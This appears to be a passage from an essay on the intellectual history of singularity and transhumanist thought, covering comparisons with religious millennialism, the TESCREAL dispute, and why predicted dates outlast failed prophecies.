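Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics and AI, such as Moravec's and Kurzweil's, with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He found in both a feeling of alienation in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Uploading closely matches this transformation. Kurzweil promises his readers that they can exchange a body that decays for one that doesn't, much as Saint Paul promised that the dead would rise "imperishable".

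But Geraci chose books written to excite the public. His elements describe the hopes people attach to superintelligence better than they describe the argument that it is coming. Good's 1965 monograph describes an intelligence explosion but not purified bodies, and Bostrom's count of doublings doesn't include either idea.

Hughes thinks the wish for a longer life in a better society is ancient, and that the Enlightenment changed only the method of pursuing it. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), scientists rather than saints work to prolong life and restore youth. By the end of the eighteenth century, Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin had all predicted that reason would eventually conquer disease and death. Hughes therefore sees transhumanism as related to religious millennialism, and shows that the two have often mixed.

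The Mormon Transhumanist Association is the clearest example of belief in the singularity mixed with millenarian religion. A document it published in 2006 lists parallels between the singularity and the Mormon Millennium, in which living people will receive glorified bodies "in the twinkling of an eye". Mormons believe that people can become gods, and the association suggests that they may have to resurrect one another, possibly with technology. Most transhumanists are much less devout. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine help, though a third claimed some kind of religion or spirituality.

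According to Hughes, most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison. He quotes a list of differences that one of them had presumably added to Wikipedia: people cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain, insiders get no privileges, nobody takes revenge on unbelievers, and the belief rests on evidence. The list is partly right. Yudkowsky admitted in 1998 that he couldn't be sure how the singularity would turn out, though he still answered "Yes" to whether it was a good thing. But some insiders did hope for privileges, which is why he made his rule in 2000.

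Other scholars treat transhumanism as politics. Taillandier's *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) takes part of its title from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. She studied mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence since the 1960s, and found three ideas of how a posthuman future would come about. In the "Promethean" version, free individuals remake themselves. In the "spontaneous" version, the change emerges from markets that nobody directs. In the "scalar" version, people weigh everyone's interests over very long periods and act on the result. She reads all three as descendants of postwar liberalism.

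This account explains the movement's disputes better than the religious one does. More's principle of spontaneous order and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* lead to very different advice, though they look alike if both are read as visions of heaven. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier trace transhumanists' plans for world order back to the First World War. In the more recent *Is Silicon Valley Afraid of Gender?*, Taillandier argues that transhumanist ideas can serve both critics of traditional gender roles and conservatives, so the alliance between Donald Trump's movement and the technology industry was not a natural result of those ideas.

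Thomas (2025) proposes adding a vertical axis to the usual left-right axis. "Up-wing" thinkers want to use technology to overcome human limits, while "down-wing" thinkers, including Thomas himself, stress ecological limits and environmental justice. The new axis captures a difference that the left-right axis misses, but it puts Yudkowsky near the effective accelerationists, even though he wants governments to ban their main project.

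### The TESCREAL dispute

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the best-known recent version of the charge. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mainly refers to Goertzel's hope that people will merge with technology and spread through space, and rationalism refers to the community around LessWrong. Longtermists give great moral weight to people in the distant future.

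Their 2024 paper, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), argues that these movements supply much of the motive for building human-level AI. It traces their values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and says that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in them. Jaiswal also reports an engineering argument that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined. Engineers test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but a machine that is supposed to do everything has no defined set of uses to test. This argument does not depend on the movements' history or beliefs.

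Torres had made the religious comparison in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres argues that some twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion had given people, so they invented a secular religion with a heaven that people build, resurrection through cryonics at Alcor, and superintelligence as its god. The parallels are real, but the claim about motives needs evidence from the people concerned, and Torres mostly offers more parallels. Julian Huxley, unlike Hanson, would have been good evidence for that claim, since he wrote a book called *Religion Without Revelation* and introduced transhumanism as a "new belief".

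Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList", but also says that Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are just variations of transhumanism. An Extropian is therefore also a transhumanist, and meets the definition through a single affiliation.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the acronym helps explain what Yudkowsky and Andreessen take for granted when they argue. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would similarly notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But people can share premises without sharing a creed, and many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might cause extinction within thirty years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy. Torres's policy supports this,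 since Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

Brennan's answer on religion is weaker. Brennan writes that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that if this makes a community religious, "I'm all for religion". But Torres's comparison was based on specific promises of eternal life, resurrection and an all-powerful mind, and the average charity tries to improve the world without promising these things.

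Hughes also rejects Torres and Gebru's label, although he had called the Singularity Institute messianic eleven years before the acronym spread. In an essay with Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, he argued that the label works like a conspiracy theory and ignores the left wing of each movement it covers. They were still making this case in 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* Hughes belongs to that left wing, so he had a personal reason to object, but he also knows better than most how bitterly the supposed allies have fought.

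### Why dates attract people and outlast failure

The religious comparison is most useful for explaining how people respond to predicted dates. Someone who expects the singularity "eventually" can put off doing anything about it, but expecting it in 2030 means deciding whether to save for retirement. People can also compare a date with their own age, and the Maes-Garreau claim depends on their doing so.

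Followers of William Miller, a New York farmer, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, many gave up. Others decided that the date was correct but that it marked the start of a new stage of Christ's work in heaven, which nobody on earth could see. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this group and now have more than twenty million members.

A failed prophecy sometimes ends belief. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous study of the subject, reported that a small flying-saucer group preached harder after the flood it expected didn't come. In 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the leader had recanted, the group had broken up and the researchers had interfered with it. A small group with one prophet and one date is vulnerable to a failed prediction. Believers in the singularity never agreed on a date, so no single missed year could prove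 them all wrong. When Clemmensen's predicted date of 2006 passed, Vinge's deadline was still 24 years away.

Clemmensen and Yudkowsky responded very differently when their expectations began to look doubtful. When Clemmensen rejoined the list in 2001, half of his ten years had passed, but he kept the date. In 2002 he argued that nobody should expect to see the singularity coming, so by his reasoning even an uneventful December 2005 would have given him no cause for doubt. Believers often protect a prophecy this way. But he also called his date arbitrary, which prophets seldom do, and he never moved it too far off to test.

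Yudkowsky still expected a singularity, but between 2000 and about 2003 he stopped assuming that it would be good. A sceptic could say that he only replaced heaven with hell, since a few people who understood the danger still had to save the world. However, his target of 2005 hadn't yet passed, so he was not explaining away a failure, as the early Adventists did when they kept their date but changed the event it was supposed to mark. He had found a mistake in his argument, and admitting it meant admitting that his own project might have killed everyone, whereas people who reinterpret a failed prophecy usually find a version that is easier for them to accept.

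### Whether the forecast is false

In 2007 readers argued about this on the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanist rhetoric. A commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" conceded that Singularitarians and religious believers had some similar motives. But the commenter pointed out that people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives, though only the antibiotics work, and concluded that "analysis of substance seems unavoidable."

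A critic answered that the movement was a cult with an unchallengeable leader, so nobody inside it could analyse the substance impartially. The critic recalled that a member of the SL4 list had confessed, apparently in earnest, to having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and that nobody there seemed to find this odd. Utilitarian replied that the movement had at least half a dozen leaders who criticised one another. Hanson's symposium supports this reply, though Yudkowsky's 1999 list gives the critic some support, since it had banned debate about whether a future was desirable.

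Even if the critic was right, the forecast could still be true. Suppose hopeful people would predict a singularity by 2030 whether or not the evidence supported one. Their prediction is then not evidence for or against it. Somebody who thought the chance was 20 per cent before hearing the prediction should still think so afterwards, however many believers there are, and has no reason to lower the figure to 5 per cent because the believers sound like Adventists.

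H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) has a millenarian plot. Scientists learn to release the energy of the atom, a war fought with atomic bombs destroys the great cities, and the survivors found a world state that abolishes war and poverty. A reader who dismissed the novel in 1914 as religious prophecy presented as science would have been right to doubt the world state, but would also have dismissed atomic bombs, which were built and used by 1945.
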